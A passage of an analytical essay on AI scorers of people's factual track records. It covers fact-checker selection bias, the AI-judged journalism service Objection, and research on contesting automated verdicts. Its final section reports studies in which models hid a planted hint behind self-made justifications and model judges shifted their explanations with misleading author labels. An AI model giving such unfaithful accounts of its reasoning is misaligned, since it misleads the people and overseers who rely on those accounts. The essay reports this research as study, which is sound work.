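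In *Introducing: Scorecards for the TV networks*, Sharockman (2014) reported that 60 percent of the claims PolitiFact had checked from Fox's pundits and hosts had received one of the three lowest ratings, compared with 46 percent for NBC and MSNBC and 18 percent for CNN. He told readers to "be cautious about using" the scorecards "to draw broad conclusions", because PolitiFact chose claims by news judgment and had not checked the networks evenly. For the same reasons, he declined in *Q&A about our new network scorecards* to name the network with the most false statements.

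Even careful writers can forget that caution. Sharockman's post itself called the 46 percent a share of "the claims made" by NBC and MSNBC's pundits and on-air staff. Jacobson (2020), in *How has Donald Trump fared on the Truth-O-Meter?*, wrote that 72 percent of Trump's statements fell in the bottom half of the scale, but the figure covered only the 853 statements PolitiFact had checked. A score shown beside a person's name in a browser would leave even less room for the caveat.

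Selection also makes groups hard to compare. Smart Politics (2011), a University of Minnesota blog, counted ratings since January 2010 and found that PolitiFact had given one of its two lowest ratings to 39 percent of Republicans' statements and 12 percent of Democrats'. The gap could come from what the politicians said or from which statements PolitiFact chose to check, and a tally cannot separate the two. Selection affects raw counts as well. Holan (2018), in *PolitiFact is not biased*, says that PolitiFact tends to check people more often after they make a series of inaccurate statements, so their totals of false ratings will grow faster partly because they are checked more.

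Research on fact-checkers suggests that they differ more over what to check than over what is true. *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers* (Markowitz, Levine and colleagues, 2023) compared 513 statements by Trump that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse with a *Washington Post* database of more than 30,000 false or misleading claims from his presidency. The *Post* had tried to be comprehensive, yet 22.6 percent of the PolitiFact statements were missing from its database. In a separate sample of 100 PolitiFact checks, FactCheck.org had covered 21 of the statements and Snopes 8. Whenever these organisations had covered the same statement, they agreed about whether it was true.

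Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, likewise found only one real conflict among 749 claims that both Snopes and PolitiFact had checked. According to its appendix, *Procedure for manual examination of matching claims in disagreement*, those 749 were about 6.4 percent of 11,639 claims, so the two had few chances to disagree. Many false stories get no check. *Political Fact-Checking Efforts are Constrained by Deficiencies in Coverage, Speed, and Reach* (2024) found that fact-checkers had covered 47 percent of the misinformation narratives it identified in the 2022 American midterm elections, and that a narrative's popularity did little to predict whether they would cover it.

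This near-unanimity is well above the 64 percent agreement among fact-checkers who rated the same 100 posts on X. The difference is probably because two newsrooms tend to publish on the same claim when it is prominent and fairly clear, whereas the people rating posts had to label whatever they got. An AI scorer that samples statements at random also has to label whatever comes up, so its sample should include a much larger share of hard cases than the archives do.

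Random sampling would still be a great improvement, and cheap AI judging makes it practical. But a scorer can reintroduce some selection by dropping statements it can't judge. Suppose it actually drew 60 of Miller's statements and dropped 20 for lack of evidence. If all 20 were accurate, her true share in the sample would be 48 out of 60, or 80 percent. If none were, it would be 47 percent. A scorer should therefore publish the number it dropped along with the score.

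### Weights, labels and old statements

Suppose 20 of Miller's 40 statements concerned housing, and the model judged 18 of them accurate. The other 20 concerned foreign policy, and it judged 10 accurate. Weighting every statement equally gives 70 percent. If nine-tenths of her public statements are about housing, weighting by how often she speaks on each subject gives 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × 50 = 86 percent. If her foreign policy remarks got four-fifths of her audience, weighting by audience gives 58 percent. All three scores are defensible, since the first describes the sample, the second her usual output and the third what people heard from her. A separate score for each subject would be more useful to someone deciding whether to believe her about rents, but with only 20 statements per subject the intervals are wide, from 70 to 97 percent for housing and from 30 to 70 percent for foreign policy.

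The setting can affect a score as much as the person being scored. Sherman and colleagues report that PolitiFact rated 79 percent of the Trump tweets it had checked mostly false or lower, while his median rating in State of the Union addresses just reached half true. A scorer that collects mostly social media posts will rate him lower than one that collects mostly speeches. Repetition can also affect a score. The *Post*'s database counted many repeated claims, which makes sense for measuring how much falsehood the public heard, but 30 repetitions of one line are not 30 independent measures of how careful someone is with facts.

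Someone has to choose a numerical value for each label between true and false. In 2026, PolitiFact's *Donald Trump* page listed 1,174 checks, with 36 statements rated true, 87 mostly true and 135 half true. His score is 22 percent if half-true statements count as accurate and 10 percent if they don't. Fact-checkers also grade severity differently. Markowitz and colleagues found only a moderate correlation, 0.45, between the *Post*'s Pinocchios and PolitiFact's labels. The *Post* gave Trump's claim to have won awards on environmental protection four Pinocchios, its harshest ordinary grade. PolitiFact rated the claim half true, noting that he had received an award for donating land.

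The age of a statement also matters. PolitiFact's scorecards include every statement it has checked, some of them years old. Miller may have been careless at 25 and careful at 40, and a reader in 2026 mostly wants to know how careful she is now. A scorer could halve the weight of a verdict every two years, so that a statement from 2020 counts an eighth as much as one from 2026. But if 20 of her 40 statements date from 2020 and 20 from 2026, the interval widens, because the weighted sample carries only as much information as about 25 equally weighted statements.

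### The reward for saying safe things

If Miller adds 40 statements that nobody would dispute, such as the date of the next council meeting, her score rises from 70 to 85 percent, although she is no more reliable about housing. If she instead deletes four of her false posts before the scorer saves them, her score rises to 78 percent.

Suppose, though, that a few landlords have convinced Miller that the official vacancy rate is wrong. If she says so and the model rates her statement accurate, she has 29 accurate statements out of 41 and gains 0.7 points. If the model rates it inaccurate, she loses 1.7 points. A new statement raises her expected score only if its chance of being rated accurate is above 70 percent, her current score. For a commentator with a score of 95, the chance must be above 95 percent. The people with the best records would have the most reason to keep quiet about anything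 uncertain, and a model that relies on the housing department's figures might mark Miller wrong even if the landlords are right.

To counter this, Forethought suggests leaderboards that combine trustworthiness with novelty. But there is no primary source for checking novelty, so Miller would have trouble contesting a verdict that she was dull. For forecasts, a cleaner method is to compare her Brier score with other people's on the same questions. If everyone else also said 95 percent, she gains nothing by saying it. Factual claims rarely come with a record of what other people believed beforehand, so I don't see an equally good fix for them.

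### Faults that no single correction can reach

Suppose the model accepts only 80 percent of accurate statements about housing. Miller's score of 28 out of 40 then most likely means that about 34 of her statements were accurate, and that the model rejected 7 of those and accepted 1 of the 6 false ones. If she disputes all 7 rejections and wins, her score rises to 35 out of 40, or 88 percent. That is slightly too high, because she has no reason to dispute the false statement the model accepted. Next year the scorer draws 40 more statements, and the same model again rejects about 7 accurate ones. Other housing economists, who never disputed anything, keep their low scores. Only a better model, or a correction applied to everyone in the field, would help them.

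Every verdict on the scorecard of 18 out of 58 is correct, so she has no entry to dispute. The same is true of a score of 58 percent that results from weighting by audience. In both cases she objects to the scorer's method, and a scorer that accepts only complaints about individual verdicts would have to reject her objection, however misleading the score.

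## How existing rating services treat the people they rate

Objection, a new service for challenging journalism, opened on April 15, 2026. Customers paid to have AI models judge something a reporter had published, and the verdict raised or lowered the reporter's "Honor Index". According to *Honor Index*, a page on the company's help site, the index ran from 0 to 1000 and reflected accuracy, sourcing and good-faith conduct. The company wrote unusually detailed rules for this track-record score, covering what a scored reporter could do. Older services such as NewsGuard and PolitiFact have their own rules. A person scored by any of these services would want to know whether it tells her that it is judging her, shows her the evidence, hears her before it publishes, and corrects its mistakes.

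### Why D'Souza founded Objection

Aron D'Souza, the founder of Objection, is a lawyer who led the lawsuit that bankrupted the gossip site Gawker in 2016. Gawker had reported in 2007 that the investor Peter Thiel was gay. Thiel later spent $10 million secretly backing the wrestler Hulk Hogan's suit against the site for publishing a sex tape, and a jury awarded Hogan $140 million. Thiel also helped fund Objection, which D'Souza called a "natural extension" of the lawsuit in a letter on its website, as Parmar reports.

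D'Souza told Ward-Brennan (*Meet the startup backed by Peter Thiel*) that the Gawker case taught him how inaccessible justice is, since even a world-famous wrestler could not afford to take Gawker through the courts. He has a point, because someone misdescribed in an article often can't pay a lawyer, and the newspaper may ignore her emails. Objection offered her a verdict in as few as three days. Like a person who wants to contest an AI score, she would be contesting a published judgment about herself.

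The lawsuit is an odd model for a service that rules on accuracy, though. Nobody disputed that the tape was real, as Coda Story's *Peter Thiel is building a parallel justice system* points out, and Hogan won on invasion of privacy and emotional harm. The service was also meant for wealthy customers. In *The website putting journalists on trial*, Roush (2026) quotes D'Souza describing the ideal client as someone with "low distribution but high wealth", meaning a rich person without much of a public following.

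### From complaint to verdict

Objection took complaints from anyone it could identify, including people not mentioned in the article they complained about. The customer picked a statement, wrote what it seemed to allege, and paid a fee. Reports of the fee differ. SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the media* gives a minimum of $2,000, and Parmar found $2,500 and $5,000 on different parts of the site. Smith, in *New Peter Thiel-backed venture lets anyone fight the press like a billionaire*, gives a range of $2,000 to $15,000. Objection's filing instructions listed packages at $2,500, $5,000 and $15,000, which explains most of the differences. The company may have raised its lowest price after the launch.

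The more expensive packages included more experienced investigators, a faster timeline and "counter-posts", which were replies on X and other platforms. According to Objection's *Pricing*, the system would immediately answer every post about the customer with the latest details of the case. For $15,000, it would send up to 200 replies a day for 30 days after the verdict, and a public relations service would distribute the case file.

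The investigators who gathered the evidence were early-career researchers in the cheapest package and former staff of the FBI, the CIA and the National Security Agency in the $15,000 one. Under Objection's *Pricing & Fees*, investigators received 70 percent of the money when their evidence "materially supports" the outcome, so a $2,500 case could pay $1,750. That seems to give them a reason to find something decisive and little reason to report that the record is unclear.

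Objection ranked evidence by how close it was to the event, with court filings, emails and transaction records first and anonymous sources "lacking a traceable origin" last. D'Souza told Ward-Brennan that an anonymous source scored "as low as a rumour" under the rating rubric. A reporter could improve a source's standing by naming the source to Objection. Popular Information's *An oligarch's dystopian scheme to discredit journalism with AI* reports D'Souza's suggestion that journalists upload identifying details to the company's AI systems, which might then issue a certificate for the source. Uploading those details would break any promise of confidentiality the reporter had made to the source.

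D'Souza defended the ranking by comparing journalism with science, which does not use anonymous sources and submits to peer review. Some discount is reasonable because readers can't question an unnamed source, though an editor often can. Chris Vlasto, who ran investigations at ABC News, told SAN that the network's lawyers and standards staff vetted such reports and required corroboration. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, gave SAN the example of a story in The Atlantic about the conduct of Kash Patel, the FBI director, which cited more than two dozen people, none of them by name. Patel denied the allegations and sued. D'Souza thought this was exactly the kind of dispute that Objection should settle, but a system that counts each of those people as a rumour has mostly decided the dispute before it examines anything.

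The file then went to a panel of language models from xAI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Mistral. Objection's *How AI-Powered Judgments Work* compares the panel to a jury that considers only the evidence in front of it. However reliable the models are, a panel that sees only the file will miss whatever the investigators missed. The company's own system, the "Judicial-Purpose Transformer", instructed the models and was supposed to eliminate bias and hallucination. Objection's *Objector FAQ* lists three possible verdicts: true, false and insufficient evidence.

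Objection's *Author Notifications & Rights* required the reporter to prove the statement and the panel to have at least 51 percent confidence in one side, a threshold the company mislabeled a "confidence interval". Together, these rules disadvantage true stories that depend on confidential sources. Suppose a minister takes a bribe in cash, an official confidentially tells a reporter, and the minister produces a clean bank statement. The panel could reach 51 percent for the minister because the bank statement ranks near the top as evidence and the official near the bottom, even though the statement would not show a cash bribe.

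### What the reporter could do

According to Objection, the reporter received a notice with the challenged claims, the customer's reading of them and a reminder that the case would proceed without her after 24 hours. Notice could also be a letter, a WhatsApp message or a comment under the article. The rules were inconsistent about whether she had a right to notice. *Author Notifications & Rights* promised it, while the *Objector FAQ* told customers that they "may invite" the author to respond.

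The reporter could then retract, correct or apologise, and if the customer accepted, the case ended without a verdict. She could submit a statement for the record, which she could not edit or withdraw. She could also dispute what the sentence meant. According to Objection's *Author FAQ*, the AI would then settle on its own interpretation, and the customer would choose whether to test that one or the reporter's.

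If a developer had complained about Ruth Miller's ironic post, "Another triumphant year for construction," Miller could have explained the irony, and the developer's literal reading would have been discarded unless the AI had also read the post that way. But the developer would still have made the final decision on which question the panel answered.

Under Objection's *Declining & Default Judgment*, a reporter who did not answer a complaint lost by default if the complaint met a minimum threshold of strength. Her Honor Index then fell, and the permanent record stated that she had been "notified but chose not to participate". Yet the *Author FAQ* told reporters that nobody was "penalized by default".

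A score that falls when a reporter refuses to take part measures her willingness to deal with Objection as well as her accuracy. D'Souza also described the score differently to Ward-Brennan, saying that every journalist in the world would get a card that marked them down for anonymous sources, emotive language, clickbait and politicised language, none of which determines whether a story is true.

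A reporter who lost could appeal on three grounds listed in Objection's *Judgments & Appeals*: new evidence, a specific error in the panel's reasoning, or a fault in the procedure. Objection's *Can I appeal an outcome?* also refers to three grounds but lists only two. It omits errors in reasoning, the ground she would need if the panel had read the right documents and misunderstood them. During an appeal, Objection would mark the verdict "in course of appeal", a simple courtesy that other scorers could copy. The appeal was not a rehearing, so she could not win merely by persuading someone that the panel had weighed the evidence badly.

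### Sackler's complaint and the Amazon story

On April 21, Gary Baum, a writer at The Hollywood Reporter, got an email saying that Michael Sackler had objected to an article Baum had written five years earlier. Sackler is a film financier and an heir to the drug company Purdue Pharma, and the article was sceptical of his image as an ethical investor. beSpacific's *Peter Thiel-Backed Tribunal Is Putting Journalists on Trial*, which reprints the opening of Baum's account, describes a web page titled "Sackler v Baum (2026)" with a countdown clock. The email warned Baum that the outcome would affect his Honor Index and invited him to upload evidence. After talking to his editors, he replied that the magazine believed the article stood on its own.

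Objection told Baum about the complaint and offered to hear him before the verdict, which is more than many scored people get. But he had not agreed to let the company judge him, his evidence was five years old, and refusing to take part could count against him. According to Roush, D'Souza later told Baum "You're Exhibit A", described the verdict on his work as part of a soft launch, and added that "building software is hard". A company still testing its software could test it on articles without naming the reporters.

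The second case was "The Public v. Hannah Broughton". Broughton had written in the British newspaper The Mirror that Amazon workers had to work around a dead colleague and were told "don't look". Her story summarised and credited a report by another outlet, The Western Edge. Parmar asked D'Souza why Objection had targeted the reporter who repeated the claim, and he answered that repetition is no defence to defamation.

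That rule is broadly right for deciding who must pay for harm, since repeating a false accusation spreads it, but it is a poor rule for a track-record score. If The Western Edge had got the story wrong, Broughton's mistake would have been to trust it, and readers would learn much less about her from that than from a detail she had invented. A fair scorer would record the claim as someone else's and perhaps score her on whether she reported it faithfully.

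The evidence was also thin. Parmar found that the file listed other stories that had repeated The Western Edge's report, including one in People magazine, but not the report itself. The report was closer to the event than any story in the file, so Objection had not followed its own ranking. The site listed the investigator as anonymous. D'Souza said that a rich person might otherwise bribe the investigator, and that the company would publish the name when the case closed. His reason resembles the one reporters give for protecting sources. But the anonymity also meant that Broughton could not find out before the verdict whether the investigator had a conflict of interest.

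### Whether anyone received a score

By late April, Objection had issued three public rulings, according to Popular Information. One was that Brigitte Macron, the wife of the French president, is not a man, a finding to which one model assigned 89 percent confidence. The others were that sexual abuse had taken place at a Christian summer camp in Missouri and that Joe Rogan had not recommended a livestock dewormer for Covid-19. The company's own employees had started every public case.

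At that point Objection had not published an Honor Index for any real journalist, only a sample that took points off for not taking part. The June accounts do not give a score for any named reporter either. The site came down in late May and was replaced by a notice that the company was "rebuilding for an epistemic and primary sourced future". D'Souza told Parmar that customers had asked for more complex investigations and would pay much more for them. The June accounts do not give a date for the site's return.

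The evidence about Objection covers only its rules and a handful of cases, so nobody can yet say how an Honor Index affects a career. Critics disagreed about how much it would matter. Salon's *Thiel-backed AI project to block bad press looks like a bust* argues that the verdicts aren't binding and reporters can opt out, but that a permanent public score gives them another reason to hesitate before writing about the rich. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told SAN that the service was a recipe for "sending mobs to harass journalists", though she doubted people would take its judgments seriously.

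I think the counter-posts make Objection's verdict harder to dismiss. Readers have to look up most ratings, but the $15,000 package would have put the verdict under every post about the customer for a month. A reporter who ignored Objection could still find its ruling beneath every mention of her story. The Daily Beast's *Why Trump's Weird Billionaire Pal Is a Threat to Press Freedoms* adds that a drawn-out review takes up a reporter's time even when the story is right.

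### How the older services compare

Like Objection, PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the person who made the claim. Its reporters ask the speaker for evidence before they publish and also look for evidence themselves. Three editors then vote on the rating, and the article lists its sources. A politician who does not reply loses the chance to make a case, but PolitiFact does not lower the rating as punishment.

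If an error might change a rating, PolitiFact's editors vote again, and the site adds a note explaining what changed. PolitiFact can also withdraw a rating. In 2020 it gave its harshest label to a virologist's claim that the Covid-19 virus was man-made. In May 2021, when scientists were disputing the question more openly, it removed the fact-check from its database without declaring the claim true, and kept an archived copy with an explanation.

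NewsGuard scores outlets against nine criteria. If an analyst expects an outlet to fail one, NewsGuard contacts the publisher for comment before it publishes and includes the response in its written report. The publisher can argue that the analyst is wrong, or it can change its practices, for example by starting to correct errors, and earn the points at a later review. The second option, recourse, suits criteria about an outlet's practices better than it would suit a record of a person's past statements, because being more careful in the future doesn't make an earlier false statement true.

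Ad Fontes Media uses panels of analysts from the left, centre and right to score individual articles or episodes, and it now adds ratings by AI models. It judges only the published work, and its method has no step for the person to respond. A podcaster who thinks the panel missed a joke can write to the company, but there is no set procedure for contesting the rating. She would also want to know whether an analyst or a model had misread her, since having another analyst read the transcript would correct her rating but not any similar errors the model had made in other people's.

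Wikipedia does not score anyone, but its volunteers write about many people who never asked for an article. In 2005 the journalist John Seigenthaler discovered that his biography had falsely linked him to the assassinations of John and Robert Kennedy for months. The policy on living people that followed tells editors to remove contentious claims that have no source or a poor one, without waiting for a discussion. An editor who wants to keep a claim has to justify it. Objection instead put the burden of proof on the reporter, who had to prove her statement, and a default judgment could stay on her record permanently.

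Wikipedia doesn't notify people about what editors write about them, and it is wary of their own testimony. In 2012 the novelist Philip Roth tried to correct an article's account of what had inspired his novel *The Human Stain*. He said an administrator told him that his own word was not enough and asked for secondary sources. Roth then published an open letter in The New Yorker, which editors could cite. Most people can't publish in a major magazine, and a scorer should let Miller explain what she meant by "soon" without having to publish an essay first.

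| Service | Tells the person? | Shows the evidence? | Hears them before publication? | Corrects mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection | Yes, with 24 hours to respond | Yes, in the case file | Yes, but silence can lower the score | By appeal, on limited grounds |
| PolitiFact | Usually, when it asks for evidence | Yes, with a list of sources | Yes, if they reply | Yes, by a new vote of editors |
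| NewsGuard | Yes, if it expects to find fault | Yes, in a written report | Yes | Yes, after a further review |
| Ad Fontes Media | No | In part, through scores for individual items | No | On request, with no set procedure |
| Wikipedia | No | Yes, through citations and the edit history | No | Yes, and poorly sourced claims come out at once |

A PolitiFact reporter can write to a senator about one claim, but an AI scorer might judge several hundred of Miller's statements in an afternoon. If it wrote to her about all of them and allowed 24 hours, she would have to give up a day's work or let the verdicts stand unanswered. NewsGuard asks for comment only when it expects to find fault, and doing the same would shorten the list. The model rejected 12 of the 40 statements in Miller's sample, and she could probably answer 12 questions in an evening or two. Wikipedia's rule could shorten the list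 further, because the scorer would drop any negative verdict that rested on a single weak source before writing to her.

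## What a person must be shown to challenge a score

Suppose the scorer does write to Miller about the 12 statements its model rejected, and gives a reason for each. One is her 2024 podcast remark that the city had built 4,000 homes the year before, which the model marked false because official data did not support it. She now knows roughly why she lost the point, but she can't tell whether the model relied on the original release or on the 2025 revision to 3,400, so she can only write back that she disagrees.

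Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, gives the example of a person who learns only that "your risk score was 0.73". She can understand the number but cannot check it, try alternatives or produce evidence against it.

### Wrong about the facts, or wrong given the data

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough!* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) formally defines a contestable decision. The definition is meant for loans, job applications and accusations of cheating, where someone must decide about a fact that nobody has observed, such as whether an applicant will repay. Let y stand for that fact, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. For Miller's statement, y is 1 if the statement was accurate.

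The decision maker has to infer y from data, x, which here would include the words of the statement and the sources the search found. Given those data, the statement has some probability p(x) of being accurate. The scorer sets a threshold, perhaps 0.5, and the warranted verdict d(x) is "accurate" when p(x) is above the threshold and "false" otherwise. The actual verdict, d̂(x̃), can differ from the warranted one because the model estimates the probability badly or because the recorded data, x̃, contain mistakes. This gives two grounds for a challenge:

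- The verdict is wrong about the facts if d̂(x̃) ≠ y. Freiesleben and colleagues call it normatively contestable.
- The verdict is wrong given the data if d̂(x̃) ≠ d(x). They call it epistemically contestable.

If every source available in 2024 had put the number of finished homes at 3,400, and the city later found 600 more missing from its register, a "false" verdict on Miller would have been justified by the data even though her claim was true. If the sources put the number at 4,000, the "false" verdict was wrong given the data.

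An error about the facts is the stronger ground for a challenge, but a loan applicant can seldom establish one, because nobody can observe whether she would have repaid a loan she never got. Miller has a better chance, because most of her factual claims concern the past and her dated predictions eventually come true or fail. But the definitions take the scorer's own rules as given, so they don't cover a complaint that the scorer should not weight Miller's remarks by audience.

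### Why common explanation methods fall short

Several methods explain a model's decision from how its output changes with its input. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have reversed the decision. LIME runs the model on many slight variations of the input and fits a simple formula to the outputs to estimate how much each detail raises or lowers the result. Anchors looks for a few conditions that almost always produce the same decision in similar cases.

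Freiesleben and colleagues applied these methods to public records of German loans. In one case a model rejected an applicant who asked for 1,344 marks but would have accepted them for 1,382. Using LIME, they likewise found that asking for more money counted in the applicant's favour. A larger loan should be harder to repay, so something is wrong with the model. But the mistake may be the acceptance at 1,382 marks, in which case the fault gives the applicant no claim to the loan.

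They prove that all three methods have this limit, even when the explanation violates a common-sense belief that is correct. In their simplest example, the data consist of one number, x, between 0 and 1, and the true chance of repayment equals x. A lender with a threshold of 0.5 should accept everyone above 0.5, but the model accepts people between 0.25 and 0.75. Someone at 0.2 is rejected and learns that the model accepts a person just above 0.25. The two are nearly identical, so the model has treated one of them wrongly, but its mistake was accepting the other person. Since most models make some errors, an error on a similar person is weak evidence that the disputed decision is wrong.

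Miller might learn that her statement would have passed if she had said "about 3,800". The cutoff between passing and failing may be in the wrong place, but a reviewer would still have to check the building figures to see whether it should move in her favour.

### Evidence that justifies a reversal

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that should lead a decision maker, by its own standards, to reverse a decision: evidence that equally good models disagree, that the recorded data are wrong, or that the decision left out something decisive.

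Disagreement among models arises because developers make many choices that have no single right answer, down to the random number that starts the training. The resulting models can be equally accurate overall and still give different answers about the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Suppose ten equally good models judge Miller's statement, and seven mark it false and three accurate. If the data warrant "accurate", seven of the models are wrong, and if they warrant "false", three are. Either way, a scorer that picked one of the ten at random had at least a 30 percent chance of picking one that was wrong:

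chance of error ≥ the smaller of (share answering "accurate", share answering "false")

If the panel is unanimous, this lower limit is zero, but the verdict could still be wrong because all ten models could have relied on the same revised figure. The formula also assumes that the record contains no mistakes.

How often good models disagree is an open question. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that relying on a single diagnostic model exposes some patients to results that depend on the random starting number. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) argues that the problem may be far milder than worst-case analysis suggests, because many models can still mostly agree. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6 each erred on about a tenth of claims in the tests by Rothermel and colleagues. They would disagree on about 20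 percent of claims, or 8 of Miller's 40 statements, if their mistakes never coincided, and on almost none if they made nearly the same mistakes. Finding the actual rate would require running both models on the same statements.

A bank would have to train extra models to do this, as Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge, but a scorer that uses ready-made language models can send the same file to a second model. Running one model repeatedly is even easier. *When Roles Fail* (2026) ran a fact-checking model five times on each political statement and kept the facts that appeared in at least two runs. This filters out one-off mistakes, but it can't show whether a different model of equal quality would have disagreed.

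Wrong data are easier to deal with. A lender may hold court records about another person with the same name, and a scorer may hold the other Ruth Miller's posts. Freiesleben and colleagues would let people see the data recorded about them and run the model on corrected data, which they call what-if access. If the correction reverses the verdict, the scorer has to change the verdict or admit that it doesn't trust its own model. Miller could restore "They are wrong" after the sentence about the landlords and see whether the verdict changes. If the words weren't hers, the scorer should delete the entry without running the model again.

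A decision can leave out decisive evidence. Freiesleben and colleagues give the example of a student accused of cheating who produces early drafts and a version history. A professor would consider these, but a model with a fixed list of inputs can't. They prove that an ideal decision maker makes no more mistakes, on average, with more evidence than with less. Real models aren't ideal, and DeVerna and colleagues found that Google's did worse at fact-checking with web search than without it. So when Miller sends the original 2024 release, a person should read it as well. She would also have to explain why it matters, which is harder than pointing out a misattributed post.

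Disagreement among models can also help a person challenge errors of interpretation. If equally good models interpret Miller's "soon" differently, that is evidence that the sentence is ambiguous.

### When a counterfactual can help

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, are somewhat more optimistic about counterfactuals, partly because they require less of them. They define contestability as giving a person information they can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they count a review, a correction or a rerun as revocation. Their account uses a triggering standard, under which the information must show a serious enough possibility of error to start a review, rather than an overturn standard, under which it must be enough to reverse the decision. An error in a case close to Miller's would rarely meet the overturn standard,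 but it might persuade somebody to look at her file.

Counterfactuals work best when they expose a forbidden reason. A rejected applicant who learns that he would have got an interview if he were white needs little else to demand a review. Similarly, a Republican might learn that a model rated a statement they made false but would have rated it accurate from a Democrat. The "false" rating might still be correct under the definitions of Freiesleben and colleagues, but the Republican would have good reason to want someone other than that model to check it.

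Other mistakes are harder to catch with a counterfactual. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its file contains the wrong debt-to-income ratio. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention that ratio, so the bank would do better to show her the file. They also imagine Yaojun, a vegan whom a hospital's model puts at high risk of chronic fatigue. He learns that the model would have put him at lower risk if he ate meat. Vegans often lack iron, which explains the pattern, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much of it. He can use the counterfactual only if he knows all of that. Miller could probably spot such an exception in a verdict about rents, but perhaps not in one about foreign policy.

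Many counterfactuals can be true of the same decision, so the decision maker can choose the convenient ones. Huang and Grote call this "explanation hacking", a term they borrow. A scorer might tell Miller that her statement would have passed if she had named a source, without mentioning that it would also have passed under a different byline. Huang and Grote propose letting people query the model themselves a limited number of times, with help from a case worker who knows the subject and has seen other challenges. They offer this as one workable arrangement and leave open how much it should cost.

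### The record of 168 legal cases

Stewart sorts the ways a challenge can fail into five types. The right-hand column applies each to a track-record score.

| Failure | What it would mean for Miller |
|---|---|
| Opacity | She sees a score of 70 and no reasons. |
| Explanation without evidence | She gets a reason, but not the saved statement or the sources. |
| Evidence without a forum | She can prove the mistake and has nobody to send the proof to. |
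| A forum without standards | Someone hears her, but no rule determines what would change the verdict. |
| Standards without remedies | The scorer agrees that it was wrong, and the score stays the same. |

Stewart argues that most research and regulation addresses only opacity. To see whether access to evidence matters, Stewart collected 168 legal cases from 2012 to 2025 about algorithmic decisions in employment, credit and insurance, housing, health care, criminal justice, government benefits and online platforms. Among the 120 cases that had ended, challengers succeeded in 101 of the 109 in which they had at least partial access to evidence, and in 1 of the 11 in which they had none. Success included settlements of at least $50,000 and findings by regulators as well as court judgments. The one success without access concerned mass lockouts from California's unemployment benefits, which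 the state reversed after a public outcry. Six of the eight defeats with access were suits against online platforms that an American immunity law protects.

The quality of the explanation made little difference. Among people with access to evidence, those who received a detailed explanation won about as often as those who received none. Four people received a detailed explanation but no access to evidence, and all four lost.

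These numbers cannot show that access helps people win, and Stewart does not claim that they do. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, and a strong case is more likely to win both a judge's order for evidence and the final judgment. Some people who got access and found nothing wrong may have dropped their cases before a ruling. Companies that fear what the evidence will reveal may settle. Another 48 cases were still open, including 17 of the 28 without access.

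Stewart also did all the coding alone. Stewart recoded 50 cases after two weeks and reached the same answer about access in 47, but a second reader might have disagreed with both rounds. The rule for borderline cases is a particular worry. Stewart coded access as partial if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim about the system. People with strong cases can usually do that, so the measure of access partly reflects the strength of the case. The totals also differ by a case or two between Stewart's tables.

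Miller can't infer from the gap between 93 percent and 9 percent how much her own chances would improve, especially since none of the cases, which come from seven fields, involved rating public speech. But the argument about fairness doesn't depend on the percentages, because a scorer that rejects her objection for lack of proof while keeping the proof in its own files hasn't judged the objection on its merits.

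### Testing the system with changed inputs

Stewart proposes a right, called counterfactual interrogation, to test a system after an adverse decision. The person could ask within 30 days for access to a separate copy of the system. She could then submit up to 50 altered versions of her case and see how the results change. She would see scores but not the model's inner workings. The organisation would have to use the version of the model that made the decision, and if it had not kept that version, the presumption would favour her.

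In Stewart's worked example, a hiring system gives Maria, who is 58, a score of 0.42 when she needs 0.60. When she changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, the score rises to 0.71. This gives her grounds for an appeal, and the employer must explain why the year should matter, but the higher score isn't enough by itself to win. Stewart would accept other grounds too, such as a harmless change that moves her ranking by more than 15 percentile points. The two sides may disagree about whether a change is harmless. An employer might argue that "25 years' experience" and "extensive experience" mean different things, and someone independent would have to decide.

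Miller could test her ironic post by adding the rest of the thread, swapping her name for another economist's, or replacing "built" with "completed". Changing the name should make no difference, but changing the wording might, because "built" could include homes that still lack doors. She would first want to run the original post several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same question.

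An irrelevant edit can change a model's choice. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave small open models a question and several short profiles, and asked them to choose one and explain which they had ruled out. Adding a sentence unrelated to the question to a profile the model had rejected sometimes changed its choice. The same sentence changed the choice less often when added to a profile the model had not mentioned. Miller should therefore compare the effect of each meaningful change with that of a meaningless one of about the same length.

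A harmless rewording can also flip a correct verdict by chance. If this happens 2 percent of the time, 50 rewordings have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one flip (1 − 0.98⁵⁰). One flip could reasonably start a review, but the reviewer should see the other 49 results before changing anything.

### Whether a model's written reasons can be trusted

A model's written reason may not describe how it reached its verdict, though Miller might assume it does. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers planted a suggested answer in a question and checked whether the models mentioned it. The models usually adopted the suggestion and justified it as if they had worked it out themselves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Both models date from early 2025, and few real questions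 contain a planted answer. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also found cases, without any planted answer, in which a model's reasoning left out important parts of its decision.

Model judges have a related problem. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five open models compare pairs of summaries that carried misleading labels about who had written them. When the researchers revealed the true labels but left the texts unchanged, the models changed their rankings 76 to 85 percent of the time. The models' explanations also shifted with the labels, even when the verdict did not. When the models first had to write notes with quotations, and could then score only from those locked notes, revealing the labels changed 5 to 22 percent of the rankings. The models were small, and the researchers give no confidence intervals, but a scorer could easily copy the method,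 which would also give Miller notes she could check against the sources.

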